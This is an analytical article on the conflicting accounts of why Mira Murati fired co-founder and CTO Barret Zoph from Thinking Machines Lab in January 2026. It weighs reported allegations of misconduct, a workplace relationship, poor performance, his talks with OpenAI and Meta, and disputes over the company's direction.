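# Why Barret Zoph was fired from Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026: the conflicting accounts

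## The company, the people and the week of the firing

Mira Murati and five other former OpenAI employees founded Thinking Machines Lab, an American artificial intelligence company, in February 2025. On 14 January 2026 Murati, its chief executive, fired one of those co-founders, Barret Zoph, who was chief technology officer. About an hour after she announced his departure, OpenAI announced that it had rehired him. The people involved and reporters have given several reasons for the firing, some of which conflict. Many of these reasons come from anonymous sources.

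### A young company with a lot of money

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and began talking to investors within a month. She had no clear product in mind then, according to people close to her, but she was plainly looking for researchers. In *Thinking Machines Lab*, a company profile for Contrary Research, Veeravalli counts roughly 30 recruits by February 2025, about 20 of them from OpenAI. The six co-founders were Murati, Zoph, Luke Metz, John Schulman, Lilian Weng and Andrew Tulloch. All had worked at OpenAI, which Schulman had helped found.

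In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, describe this as the largest seed round Silicon Valley had ever seen. A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led it, and Nvidia, AMD, Accel and Cisco took part. Two other reports give lower figures. Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources, put the valuation at $10 billion in *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people* (2026), which would match the usual figure if he left out the $2 billion raised. Axios, in *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026), gave $8 billion before the investment, which would make it about $10 billion afterward, still below the usual figure.

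By November 2025 Murati was discussing another funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion, roughly four times the July valuation, but she had not closed it when she fired Zoph. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* cites a person with knowledge of the fundraising who said the company was later negotiating to raise $1 billion or more at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new investment.

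Investors were paying mostly for the staff and their prospects, because in January 2026 Thinking Machines had only one product, Tinker, which it had released to a limited group of users the previous October. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing AI model to a particular job. A researcher writes the training code on an ordinary laptop, and Tinker runs it on large clusters of chips and handles crashes and scheduling. The models it fine-tuned were open ones from other organizations, such as Meta's Llama. Thinking Machines did not release its own model until July 2026, when it published *Inkling* (2026).

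In August 2025 Meta made very large offers to more than a dozen researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, and according to Veeravalli, all of them said no at first. Tulloch, whose offer was reportedly worth $1.5 billion over several years, then changed his mind and left for Meta in October. He was the first co-founder to leave.

### The people

Murati had been OpenAI's chief technology officer. She ran the company for a few days as interim chief when its board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* recounts that she and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had both raised concerns about Altman with the board, though both later signed the petition for his return. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Tearing Apart His Former Colleague's Startup* emphasized this history when Altman's company hired Murati's co-founders, but offered no evidence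 that it was connected to the hiring.

Zoph joined Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, in 2016 and moved to OpenAI in August 2022. He became a vice president of research there and ran post-training, which turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. He left in the autumn of 2024, at about the same time as Murati. His second spell at OpenAI began in January 2026 and lasted five months, according to *Barret Zoph se va otra vez de OpenAI* (2026) on the Spanish site TIC's en la Web. Google then hired him as a vice president of research to work on its Gemini models, as the Chinese site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026).

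Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left with Zoph in January. Both had worked at OpenAI, where Metz was on the senior technical staff. Metz was a co-founder of Thinking Machines. Schoenholz was not formally a co-founder but belonged to what the company called its founding team, and some press accounts don't clearly distinguish the two.

Soumith Chintala, who took over Zoph's job, was not part of this circle. He was a longtime AI researcher at Meta and a co-creator of PyTorch, a widely used software framework for building AI models, as The Rundown AI notes in *Murati's co-founders return to OpenAI*. He had joined Thinking Machines only in November 2025.

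Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, led its product efforts. She announced Zoph's hiring and became his boss. She has since moved to a part-time advisory role, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*.

### 12 to 15 January 2026

The accounts conflict about motives much more than about events. The following sequence is common ground:

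- Monday 12 January: Murati meets Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz.
- Wednesday 14 January: Murati fires Zoph and tells the staff at a company-wide meeting (the all-hands).
- The same day, 4:13 pm: Murati posts on X that the company has "parted ways" with Zoph and that Chintala is the new chief technology officer.
- The same day, 5:11 pm: Simo posts on X that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz are joining OpenAI.
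- Thursday 15 January: reports name two more researchers who are leaving, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell.

Schoenholz invited Murati to the 12 January meeting, according to a New York Times article whose opening Infinity Compliance reposted as *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*. The conversation turned to the company's direction and who should have the final say on technical decisions.

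Murati wrote on X, "We have parted ways with Barret Zoph," and went on to praise Chintala, in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026). Her neutral wording could describe a resignation or a dismissal, but nobody claims that Zoph resigned. Simo wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff that Murati had fired him, and Zoph spoke of "my termination" in a statement that The Independent quoted in *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired ...* (2026). Kylie Robison, a reporter for the technology publication Core Memory, had broken the news before Murati's post.

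Simo posted 58 minutes after Murati, according to the times in Veeravalli's profile. Simo wrote that Zoph would report to her, and that Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph. She added that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", which Bloomberg Law quoted that evening in *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026). If that is right, OpenAI's recruiting began before the 12 January meeting and cannot have been a reaction to the firing. Simo's statement doesn't establish how much Murati knew about the recruiting, or whether Zoph had accepted an offer by the time Murati dismissed him. Neither post gave a reason for the firing.

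While the all-hands was still going on, Metz and Schoenholz each announced on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, that they were quitting, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*, which cites one unnamed person. This is plausible, since OpenAI announced both men as new hires the same day, but the timing rests on that one person's account.

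The Decoder, in *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, counted five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI. About a week after the firing, the New York Times reported that about nine more people, out of a staff of roughly 100, had followed the first three to OpenAI or had offers to do so. With Tulloch, Zoph and Metz gone, half of the six co-founders had left in under a year. Weng stepped down in July 2026 and also returned to OpenAI.

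Several of the company's investors said the announcement caught them completely off guard, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines' Personnel Shake-Up* (2026).

### Who is talking, and why it matters

An anonymous source is a person whose identity the reporter knows and the reader does not. The reporter and the source usually agree on terms before they talk, including how the article will describe the source. Sources ask for anonymity because they could lose a job, breach a confidentiality agreement or anger a former friend. The description is often deliberately vague. "A person familiar with the matter" may have witnessed the events or heard about them from someone who did. Kahn and Goldman were more specific than most reporters when they quoted a former OpenAI researcher "in contact with employees at Thinking Machines", so readers can tell that the information is second-hand.

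A source "close to" a company could be an executive, a board member, an investor, a lawyer or a publicist. Such people are worth quoting because they have inside knowledge, but they may also own shares in the company or answer to its chief executive. In January 2026, anyone close to Thinking Machines had a reason to care how the firing was reported, because the company was trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation and had just lost its chief technology officer to a competitor. People close to OpenAI also had an interest, since OpenAI had just given Zoph a senior job and would not want him to start with a damaged reputation.

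A source with a stake doesn't necessarily give a slanted account, though. Heath's sources "close to Thinking Machines" told him that the company lacked a clear product or business strategy and was struggling to raise its next round, which no loyal spokesperson would plant. A person described this way probably has access and may have a stake, but readers have to judge the rest from what the person says and whether anyone else confirms it.

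Some of the coverage relies on other outlets' reporting. The Decoder's account of the all-hands comes from The Information, which had it from one person. Gizmodo's comes largely from Core Memory and Wired, and The Independent's from the Wall Street Journal. Ten articles may therefore rest on two or three conversations. Even when two reporters did their own interviews, readers usually cannot tell whether they spoke to the same person.

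Named sources have interests too, but the public can hold them accountable for what they say. Few named sources commented at first. When Kahn and Goldman asked for comment in the week of the firing, Zoph, OpenAI and Thinking Machines either did not answer or gave no response for publication.

### Firing someone without giving a reason

In California, where many technology companies have their offices, the law does not generally require a company to tell its chief technology officer why it is dismissing him. Employment there is "at will" by default. Under section 2922 of the state's Labor Code, which Justia reproduces in *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), either side may end a job that has no specified term by giving notice to the other. The section does not require a reason, but other laws forbid certain reasons, such as race or retaliation for reporting a crime.

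If an employee has a contract, written or oral, its terms override the at-will default and govern how the job ends, according to *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, the California Chamber of Commerce's guidance for employers. This matters more for a founder than for most employees because senior executives often negotiate contracts that define "cause" for dismissal, and the definition can affect how much severance pay they get or how many shares they keep. Zoph's contract is not public, so nobody outside the dispute can say whether Thinking Machines needed cause to fire him, or whether having cause affected how much money he received.

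Under the at-will rule, the company may have had no duty to explain the firing to Zoph, and the firing could have been lawful without any reason Murati gave the staff. So the company may have had a reason even if it gave him none, and if Murati did give the staff a reason, it may not have been the deciding one.

### Three meanings of "why"

Suppose a restaurant owner and her chef have argued about the menu for a year. One Friday the chef arrives two hours late, and she fires him that night. On Saturday she tells the waiters she fired him for being unreliable. There are three reasonable answers to why the chef lost his job.

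The stated reason is what the owner told the waiters. The trigger is the late arrival, which led her to fire him that Friday rather than at another time. The underlying cause may be the argument about the menu, a longer-running problem without which she would have forgiven him for being late. All three answers can be true at once, so a waiter and a cook who insist on different ones have not refuted each other.

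The same confusion appears throughout the coverage of Zoph's firing. Murati's words at the all-hands are evidence of the stated reason. The two days between the 12 January meeting and the dismissal, and what Murati learned in them, matter most for identifying the trigger. An underlying cause would have to date back further, to the company's first year.

A company may give its staff one reason for a firing and give the person being fired a different reason, or none. An employee who says "they never gave me that reason" and a colleague who says "that is the reason they gave us" could therefore both be telling the truth.

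## The reports of "unethical conduct" and shared confidential information

Kylie Robison first reported the firing publicly in a post on X on 14 January, writing that Thinking Machines had terminated Zoph "due to unethical conduct according to two sources familiar with the matter". She did not describe the conduct. She added that Murati had announced the news at an all-hands that day and that Chintala would take over. The financial news service Benzinga reproduced the post in full in *Barret Zoph Reportedly Fired From Thinking Machines By Mira Murati* (Gairola, 2026).

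Robison attributed the reason to her two sources, not to Murati, and put no quotation marks around the phrase. It may have been Murati's own wording, the sources' shorthand for something she said at greater length, or Robison's summary of what they told her. The "news" that Murati announced could have been the firing alone or the firing and the reason for it. If Murati used the phrase, it is the company's stated reason, but if the sources chose it, it is two people's opinion of why she fired Zoph.

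"Unethical conduct" also has no fixed meaning. A company might use it for expense fraud, harassment, lying to a manager, hiding a conflict of interest or leaking documents. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether an act was unethical. For example, if an executive interviewed with a competitor while still attending his own company's planning meetings, some managers would call that unethical and others would call it a normal job search.

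Fidji Simo's note to OpenAI staff that day (the Simo memo) was no more specific. She told them they might have seen claims that Thinking Machines fired Zoph for "unethical reasons", and wrote, "We do not share these concerns," in a passage that Kahn and Goldman quoted from Bloomberg. By Wednesday night, outsiders still had no way of knowing what conduct Simo or the accusers close to Thinking Machines were referring to.

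### What Murati told her staff

The all-hands should have had plenty of witnesses, but the published versions of what Murati told employees differ.

| Report | Reason Murati gave staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Information's newsletter, 15 January | "Unethical conduct" | One person with knowledge of the situation |
| Kahn and Goldman, 16 January | "Unethical conduct" | A report from Core Memory, Robison's publication |
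| The Information's later article | Poor performance and speaking with competitors | One person familiar with the matter |
| The Wall Street Journal, as retold by The Independent | Issues with his performance and conduct | An internal statement by Murati |

Kahn and Goldman's newsletter attributes the phrase "unethical conduct" to Murati, which Robison's post does not do. The newsletter has its own source for the claim, though that person could also be one of Robison's two sources.

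Stephanie Palazzolo wrote The Information's newsletter item and co-wrote its later article with Erin Woo, so competing newsrooms with different sources can't explain why the two versions differ. She may have found a second person who remembered the meeting differently, or gone back to the first for more detail. The earlier source could have meant "speaking with competitors" by unethical conduct. Poor performance is harder to fit under that label, since few people would call an executive unethical for getting too little done.

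One innocent explanation is that Murati gave several reasons and her listeners passed on different ones. Someone describing a tense meeting to a reporter an hour later might well repeat only the most shocking part. The Journal's "internal statement" may also have been a written message, separate from what she said at the all-hands. A less charitable explanation, which the reports also fit, is that the account changed during the week. Hearing "unethical conduct" would lead people to ask what he did, and people near the company may have started to mention performance because they had no answer they were willing to give.

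In August, Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026) gave a fuller wording, quoting Murati as telling staff that Zoph had "a history of performance, conduct and trust issues". If she did say that, the earlier accounts mostly agree, since each would have reported part of the same list. The word "history" would also suggest a longer-running problem rather than something she discovered that week. But the quotation comes from an e-commerce news site seven months after the event. It is so similar to the Journal's description that both may come from the same statement, in which case it would not be separate confirmation.

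Even a recording of the all-hands would only show what reason Murati gave her staff. She could have been mistaken or unfair, and Zoph says the company never told him that unethical conduct was a reason for firing him.

### The allegation about confidential information

By midnight on 14 January, a much more specific claim was circulating. Gairola reported that one unnamed person familiar with Thinking Machines had told Wired that Zoph was accused of sharing confidential company information with rival firms. Gairola did not say who had accused him.

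Other writers summarized the same source more strongly. In The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines*, the source claims outright that Zoph passed the information on. The exact wording of either summary is weak evidence of what the source said, particularly as Benzinga discloses that AI tools helped produce Gairola's article. Still, the difference matters, because a report that somebody accused Zoph of sharing secrets can be true even if he never shared any.

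A suspicion inside the company would be weaker still. Any company that learns its chief technology officer may be joining a competitor will wonder, without any evidence, what he has already told that competitor. An executive could therefore honestly say the company had concerns about confidential information even if nobody there had found a leak. Those concerns would be a reason to check his messages and file transfers, and perhaps to cut off his access, but they wouldn't establish that he had done anything.

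None of these accounts identifies the information. It might have been a training method, plans for an unreleased model, fundraising terms or a list of unhappy colleagues. A training method could save a competitor months of work, while a list of unhappy colleagues would help it recruit. Losing staff that way is a nuisance for a company, but much less serious than having its technology stolen.

The accounts don't name a recipient either. The Decoder's own guess was that OpenAI "would be the obvious candidate", since Zoph was on his way there. By Simo's account, OpenAI had been recruiting him for weeks, so he had the opportunity to tell it things he shouldn't have, but the same is true of nearly everyone who changes jobs within an industry. The allegation also referred to "competitors" in the plural, which doesn't fit well with OpenAI as the only recipient. If Simo's own company was a recipient,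 though, she was hardly a neutral judge when she dismissed the concerns.

The reports also give no date for the alleged leak, and this gap matters most for explaining the firing. If Murati found evidence of a leak between the 12 January meeting and the all-hands, it could have been the trigger. If she had known about one since the autumn, it would be unclear why she kept Zoph on as chief technology officer until January. If she began to worry about a leak only after learning that he might leave, her worry was partly a consequence of his plans and can't easily be an independent reason for firing him.

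No account describes the evidence. The company might have had download logs, a forwarded document, a tip from someone at another company or an admission, or it might have known only that Zoph was talking to OpenAI.

Companies can make far more specific accusations than this. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued one of its former researchers in August 2025. xAI named the man, said that the secrets concerned its Grok system, and alleged that he meant to take them to OpenAI. It also alleged that he sold about $7 million of stock, quit three days later, and admitted the theft in writing with a criminal attorney present. A complaint proves nothing by itself, but the researcher knew what xAI said he had taken and could answer it, and a court could ask to see the written admission. Zoph could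 deny the allegation against him in general terms, but he could not show that a particular document had never left the company, because nobody had said which document was at issue.

### Talking to a rival and giving it secrets

The phrase "speaking with competitors" in The Information's later article could describe a job search or a leak. The two are easy to confuse because a leak to a future employer would probably happen during a job search. Zoph was certainly in touch with at least one competitor, since OpenAI announced his hiring within the hour, but that contact is not evidence that he gave OpenAI confidential information.

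American trade secret law makes a similar distinction. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. xAI also sued OpenAI, and Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed xAI's amended complaint. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, the litigator Sarah Tishler explains the ruling by saying that a company can recruit a competitor's staff without stealing its secrets. To win under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, she said, xAI needed to prove that the secrets had reached OpenAI and that OpenAI had used them, not just that OpenAI had hired people who knew them.

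The xAI ruling concerned what a company must prove against a competitor that hires its staff, so it doesn't establish whether Zoph broke a rule. "Confidential information" is also a wider category than trade secrets. Employment contracts often cover internal matters that no court would treat as a trade secret, such as salaries or the company's plans for the next quarter. An employee can breach such a contract without sharing anything a competitor could use to build its products.

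M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and former venture capitalist, suggested in *OpenAI Transfers Their Drama IP to Thinking Machines Lab* that even Zoph's willingness to leave could count as confidential company information "if you stretch". On his reading, Zoph told Murati he might go, she fired him before he could, and the talk of unethical conduct gave her a respectable reason for the dismissal. Siegler called this speculation and said he had no inside knowledge. He also disclosed that GV, the venture firm where he had been a partner for over a decade, had invested in Thinking Machines after he left. His theory fits the sequence of events, but so does a version in which Murati learned of a real leak on the Tuesday. Siegler does show that very little would have to be true for someone to make the allegation in good faith.

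A chief technology officer knows the research plans and which colleagues are restless, and people tell him things on the assumption that he is staying. A chief executive could reasonably feel that he had crossed an ethical line by negotiating with a direct competitor for weeks while still hearing all this, even if he repeated none of it. If that was Murati's complaint, "unethical conduct" and "speaking with competitors" would describe the same thing, and Zoph need not have shared any confidential information. Her grievance would still be real, but much milder than most readers would have assumed from the coverage.

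### How the claims merged

Robison's two sources said that Zoph was fired for unethical conduct but did not say what the conduct was. Wired's source separately described an act. It was natural to assume that this act was the unethical conduct, and a careful writer could have offered that as a possibility.

eWEEK's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders* (2026), published two days after the firing, went much further. It told readers that Thinking Machines had fired Zoph for unethical conduct "after sources revealed" that he had passed confidential material to competitors. There is no "allegedly" in the sentence, and one can only "reveal" something that is true. One source has become several. The word "after" also creates a sequence of events that nobody had reported, in which sources exposed a leak and the company then fired him for it. The sources in question were talking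 to journalists about a firing. There is no report that they exposed anything to Murati beforehand.

In its next sentence, eWEEK wrote that Zoph had told Murati he was considering leaving and then "found himself terminated". That is OpenAI's version, from the Simo memo, and eWEEK also presented it as fact, so the missing attributions were probably carelessness rather than a campaign against Zoph. The writer combined claims from people close to each company without attributing either, which produced an account that neither company had given.

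Other outlets made smaller changes. Gizmodo kept the word "allegedly" but turned Wired's one source into "sources close to Thinking Machines". A reader of both Gizmodo and eWEEK might reasonably have concluded that several people had confirmed the leak, but both outlets were repeating one person's claim. Kahn and Goldman, writing on the same day as eWEEK, reported the "unethical conduct" claim with its attribution and left out the confidentiality allegation.

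When Zoph left OpenAI again in June, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) said that he had left Thinking Machines in January over "alleged misconduct". This is more cautious than eWEEK's sentence, but it omits the details of the accusation that earlier reports had included.

### Why the reports still carry weight

These reports deserve more weight than gossip from a company that had just lost its chief technology officer. Robison had the phrase "unethical conduct" before Murati had said anything in public, so her sources can't have picked it up from press coverage. Palazzolo's source gave the same phrase within a day and attributed it to Murati. The Journal then described an internal statement that mentioned conduct. These reporters worked for three different publications, and a large part of the staff could have corrected them if they had misreported the substance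 of Murati's remarks.

Some support also comes from the opposing side. The Information's newsletter, citing Wired, reported that Simo wrote in her memo that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about Zoph. This suggests that even the executive hiring him accepted that Murati had concerns of some kind. The support is limited because the passage Bloomberg quoted refers to "information from sources", and Simo may have been responding only to what she had read that afternoon.

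Firing Zoph was also a risk for Murati, because she was in the middle of raising money and investors do not like to hear that a founder has fired her chief technology officer for misconduct. One could argue that she wouldn't have done it without a serious reason, but that argument is weaker if he was already considering leaving. According to the Simo memo, he had told her on the Monday that he might leave. If so, she may have expected to lose him anyway. Firing him would then have done her less harm than it appears, and a complaint about his conduct could have made his departure look like her decision.

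Robison had two sources, Palazzolo one or two, Wired one, and the Journal an unknown number. Some of these sources may be the same people. Anyone who was at the all-hands would also have been repeating Murati's view of Zoph, and may not have seen the conduct themselves.

Murati probably did tell her staff that Zoph's conduct was part of the reason for firing him. The claim that he gave secrets to competitors has much less evidence behind it, and she may not have meant that. On 17 January Siegler updated his article to say that several reports now tied the alleged misconduct to a relationship within the company, which Zoph may have lied about when confronted. If that was the conduct Murati meant, eWEEK had combined two unrelated accusations.

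## The account based on performance and a workplace relationship

Wired had published one such report the day before, on 16 January. It said a relationship between Zoph and a colleague was probably the "serious misconduct" that earlier coverage had mentioned, and that the founders' working relationship broke down over the following months. The Wall Street Journal then published a more detailed account, which The Independent summarized on 22 January. In both accounts, the trouble began about six months before the firing, well before OpenAI's "several weeks" of recruiting.

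### What the Journal reported

According to the Journal's sources, Murati learned in the summer of 2025 that Zoph was dating a colleague who did not report to him. He denied the relationship at first, but he and the colleague later confirmed it. He took a break from work and returned in July to a technical role with fewer responsibilities. Over the following months, Murati became concerned about how much he was getting done. On 12 January she asked him why he had not been doing his job, and two days later she fired him.

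Most of this comes from people the Journal did not name. Only Murati, Zoph, the colleague, and perhaps a lawyer or a board member could have seen the summer's events first-hand. The Journal's sources either belonged to that group or were repeating what somebody in it had told them. They may well be right, but several of them could be relying on the same person's version of a private conversation.

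The relationship still has better support than the alleged leak of confidential information, which rested on one person's word. Two newsrooms reported the relationship within about a week, and the Journal also got replies from Zoph. The replies that The Independent carried are about his work and why he was dismissed, and none disputes the relationship. He may not have wanted to discuss his private life with a newspaper, so this isn't an admission.

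If Murati found out in the summer and Zoph was back at work in July, then the discovery, the denial, the confirmation and his break from work all happened within about two months, and possibly within a few weeks. Thinking Machines was then less than half a year old.

### His work after July

An individual contributor is an employee who does technical work and manages few or no people. At an AI company, that usually means writing code and running experiments. A chief technology officer would normally spend more time hiring researchers, settling technical disputes and deciding which projects get computing power.

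The Journal's sources described Zoph's new role as a reduction in his responsibilities. He told the Journal that managers commonly return to individual contributor work, which is a fair point but doesn't settle whether he asked for the change or his boss imposed it. Zoph still had the title of chief technology officer in January, so people outside the company had little reason to think anything had changed.

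He said he worked as a contributor for two months and took part in several projects. Two months from July would end in September, but Murati fired him in mid-January, and The Independent's summary does not explain what he did in between. If he went back to managing in the autumn, Murati presumably still trusted him enough to allow it, and her serious doubts would have begun later in the year. If he stayed in the smaller role, he may have been counting only part of his time in it, or he and the company may disagree about when it ended.

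Zoph also said that he took time off in the winter because of an illness and a death in his family. Murati's complaint was about "recent months," which included the winter. Someone who had been away would naturally have finished less work, and it would be unfair to call that poor performance. The Independent does not report how long he was away, so the absence could explain most of the shortfall or only a little of it.

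The description of the shortfall is just as vague. The Independent's summary mentions concerns about productivity, but no missed deadline, abandoned project or bad review. Research productivity is hard to judge over a few months, because a good researcher can spend that long on an experiment that fails. It's also unclear what standard Murati was applying. With fewer responsibilities, Zoph could have been doing the smaller job adequately while falling far short of what she expected from a co-founder and chief technology officer.

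Murati's complaint about Zoph's work does at least seem to predate the Journal's article. A source had already told Woo and Palazzolo of The Information that she raised it at the all-hands. According to the Journal, she had raised it two days earlier, at the 12 January meeting, in front of Metz and Schoenholz. They could confirm or contradict this, though both left for OpenAI with Zoph and so would not be neutral witnesses. If Murati did complain to Zoph's face that Monday, it would be harder to dismiss the complaint as an excuse she came up with after firing him.

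This evidence makes it more likely that Murati believed the complaint, or at least that she was already prepared to make it before Zoph's departure publicly embarrassed the company. It doesn't show that the complaint was justified.

### The colleague's position and the company's rules

The Independent calls the colleague a "junior employee" and uses "junior" in its headline, while Wired reported that she held a leadership role in another department. These descriptions could both be accurate. A co-founder and chief technology officer outranks nearly everyone at a company of about 100 people, including department heads, so "junior" may mean only that she was junior to him. Many readers will have assumed she was just starting her career, which Wired's description makes unlikely.

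Her seniority matters because the usual objection to relationships at work is that one person may control the other's pay, assignments or promotion. Neither outlet describes Zoph as having such direct authority over her. A founder can have a lot of influence over people who don't report to him, because their managers want to stay on good terms with him, but no source has said that Zoph used such influence.

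No published report shows which company rule, if any, Zoph broke. Some employers forbid relationships only between managers and the people who report to them, a rule that would not have covered this one. Others require employees to disclose any relationship with a colleague, or hold executives to a stricter standard. Thinking Machines was so new in the summer of 2025 that it may not have had a written policy. Without knowing the rule, readers can't tell whether "misconduct" here means a breach of policy or Murati's own disapproval.

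Zoph's denial may have bothered Murati more than the relationship did. A chief executive might consider a relationship outside the reporting line a private matter and still mind very much if a co-founder lied to her about it. Siegler suggested that Zoph may have lied, which goes slightly further than The Independent's report that he initially denied the relationship. Whether the denial was a lie depends on exactly what she asked and what was true at the time. If he did mislead her, that would explain why people close to the company talked about ethics, and it would fit the phrase "trust issues", which Shopifreaks later attributed to Murati.

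### Why January and not July?

It is hard to see why Murati would have fired Zoph in January over a relationship she had been able to accept in July. She had known about it since the summer, but she let him come back, left him with his title and worked with him for about another six months.

Wired's source said that Murati fired him over issues that arose afterwards. That would answer the objection, but it would also mean that she dealt with the relationship in the summer and fired him for something else. This account is hard to reconcile with Wired's suggestion that the relationship was the "serious misconduct" in earlier reports, because Robison had reported misconduct as the reason for the firing. Both claims can be true only if the summer's events were one of several complaints against him.

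Poor performance is the most obvious candidate for a later issue. It explains the delay fairly well, because a manager needs some months to see a pattern, but it doesn't explain the date. Murati could have acted on a disappointing autumn just as easily in mid-December or at the end of January as on 14 January. Zoph's output could therefore be part of the underlying cause, but the trigger would have to be something that happened that week. It could have been the argument on the Monday or, if the Simo memo is right, Zoph telling her the same day that he was considering leaving.

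Keeping Zoph on for six months doesn't necessarily mean that Murati had forgiven him. She had practical reasons to wait, although no source has attributed them to her. In July she was raising the $2 billion, and after Tulloch left in October, firing Zoph would have meant losing a second co-founder almost immediately. She had no obvious replacement for him until Chintala arrived in November. But she was still trying to raise money in January, so not wanting to alarm investors can't explain why she stopped waiting then.

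The delay is even easier to explain if the relationship led to the firing indirectly. According to Siegler's summary of the reports, the episode may have led Zoph to look for other opportunities, and he talked to Meta before settling on OpenAI. In that case, the relationship or his denial of it would have damaged Murati's trust in him, the worsening atmosphere would have encouraged him to look elsewhere, and his job search would have got him fired. That sequence could easily take six months. Talks with both companies would also explain why Woo and Palazzolo's source spoke of "competitors" in the plural, even if no one leaked anything.

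It would still matter whether his work suffered before or after he started looking for another job. An executive who plans to leave may put less into his job, which Murati could reasonably resent, but losing his boss's confidence also gives him a good reason to leave, whether or not her criticism is fair. Simo said the hiring had been in the works for "several weeks", which suggests that OpenAI began recruiting him around December. If Murati was already unhappy with his output in early autumn, his talks with OpenAI probably weren't the cause, though his talks with Meta might have been.

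## The dispute over the company's direction and who should run it

Zoph may have been thinking about leaving for longer than Simo's "several weeks" suggests. According to a New York Times article of 22 January, reposted by Infinity Compliance, he had been talking to Sam Altman about returning to OpenAI since October 2025, without Murati's knowledge. The Times also reported that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had become deeply unhappy with the direction of Thinking Machines and had urged Murati to make a deal with another company. In this account, the firing ended a struggle over what the company should do and who should decide.

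### Zoph's talks with OpenAI and Meta

Simo and the Times could both be right about the dates, since Simo may have been counting from when OpenAI started arranging jobs for three people, rather than from a conversation in October about coming back. But if the Times is right, Zoph was considering a return to OpenAI for much of the time that Murati was unhappy with his work.

Also in October, Tulloch left for Meta. A month later, Murati was asking investors to value the company at about $50 billion, largely because of its researchers, while Zoph, her chief technology officer, was privately discussing a return to a competitor. She could reasonably have felt deceived when she found out, though it isn't clear when she did. Zoph had an ordinary reason to keep quiet, since an executive who tells his boss he is considering other jobs may lose his own before he has a new one.

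He also approached Meta Superintelligence Labs. 机器之心's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026), a Chinese article about his career, repeats Wired's report that he began contacting other companies in the months after Thinking Machines' leaders spoke to him about his relationship with a colleague. If that order is right, his job search can't have started the trouble.

Zoph's conversations about a job were separate from Meta's talks about buying the company. He would have had a conflict of interest if he had urged his boss to sell to Meta while discussing a job there, but none of these reports establishes that he did both at once. The sale talks may well have ended before he started looking for a job.

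### What to build, and whether to sell

Wired's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* quoted a source who said people at the company had long disagreed about what to build: "it was about the product, the technology, and the future." The source objected to the idea that the week's personnel changes were all about Zoph. The source did not describe the competing plans, so it's unclear what Zoph wanted to build that Murati did not.

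Reports give more detail about the complaint that the company was moving slowly. The day after the firing, Heath's newsletter Sources reported that Thinking Machines had not been training a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind ChatGPT. Researchers who had come from OpenAI were used to releasing such models regularly. Murati herself told her staff on Slack in the summer of 2025, after they turned down Meta's first offers, that they had no reason to gloat because they hadn't yet built a product, according to The Information's profile *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati*.

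The argument over products may already have ended by January. The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman said the lack of clarity had frustrated people inside Thinking Machines, but that these issues "have been resolved more recently". That seems to contradict the Times. But if the dispute ended in the chief executive's favor, most of the staff could have considered it resolved even if the people who lost did not. Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, six months later, so Murati either had plans for one in January or made them soon afterward.

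Accounts of Meta's interest in buying the company also differ. The Times reported that Meta had discussed a purchase. Heath's sources told him that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approached Murati earlier in 2025 but that the talks didn't get far. NDTV's *What Meta Did After Mira Murati Rejected Mark Zuckerberg's Offer* reports that she turned him down, but also includes a denial by Meta spokesman Andy Stone that Meta was seeking to acquire the company. Stone's denial doesn't rule out an earlier approach.

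How reasonable the complaint against Murati was depends on whether she rejected an offer from Meta or the talks ended without one. If she turned down a firm offer, her colleagues could blame her when the company later struggled to raise money. If Meta never made one, they were asking her for a deal she may have had no way to close. The Times added that she had developed closer ties with the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but that no transaction followed. It's not clear that Anthropic ever considered buying Thinking Machines.

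A sale to a large company could have given the lab money and computing power at once, and the researchers could have stopped worrying about the next funding round. According to 机器之心, later reports said the fundraising talks at a $50 billion valuation had ended without a deal by January, so the case for selling was probably stronger then than it had been in the summer. But Murati would have had to give up control of a company less than a year old, perhaps for much less than the valuation she was seeking from investors.

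### The 12 January meeting

Schoenholz asked Murati to join him, Zoph and Metz that Monday. According to the Wall Street Journal, whose account The Independent summarized, the three men argued that Zoph should have more decision-making power. Murati asked in response why Zoph hadn't been doing his job in recent months.

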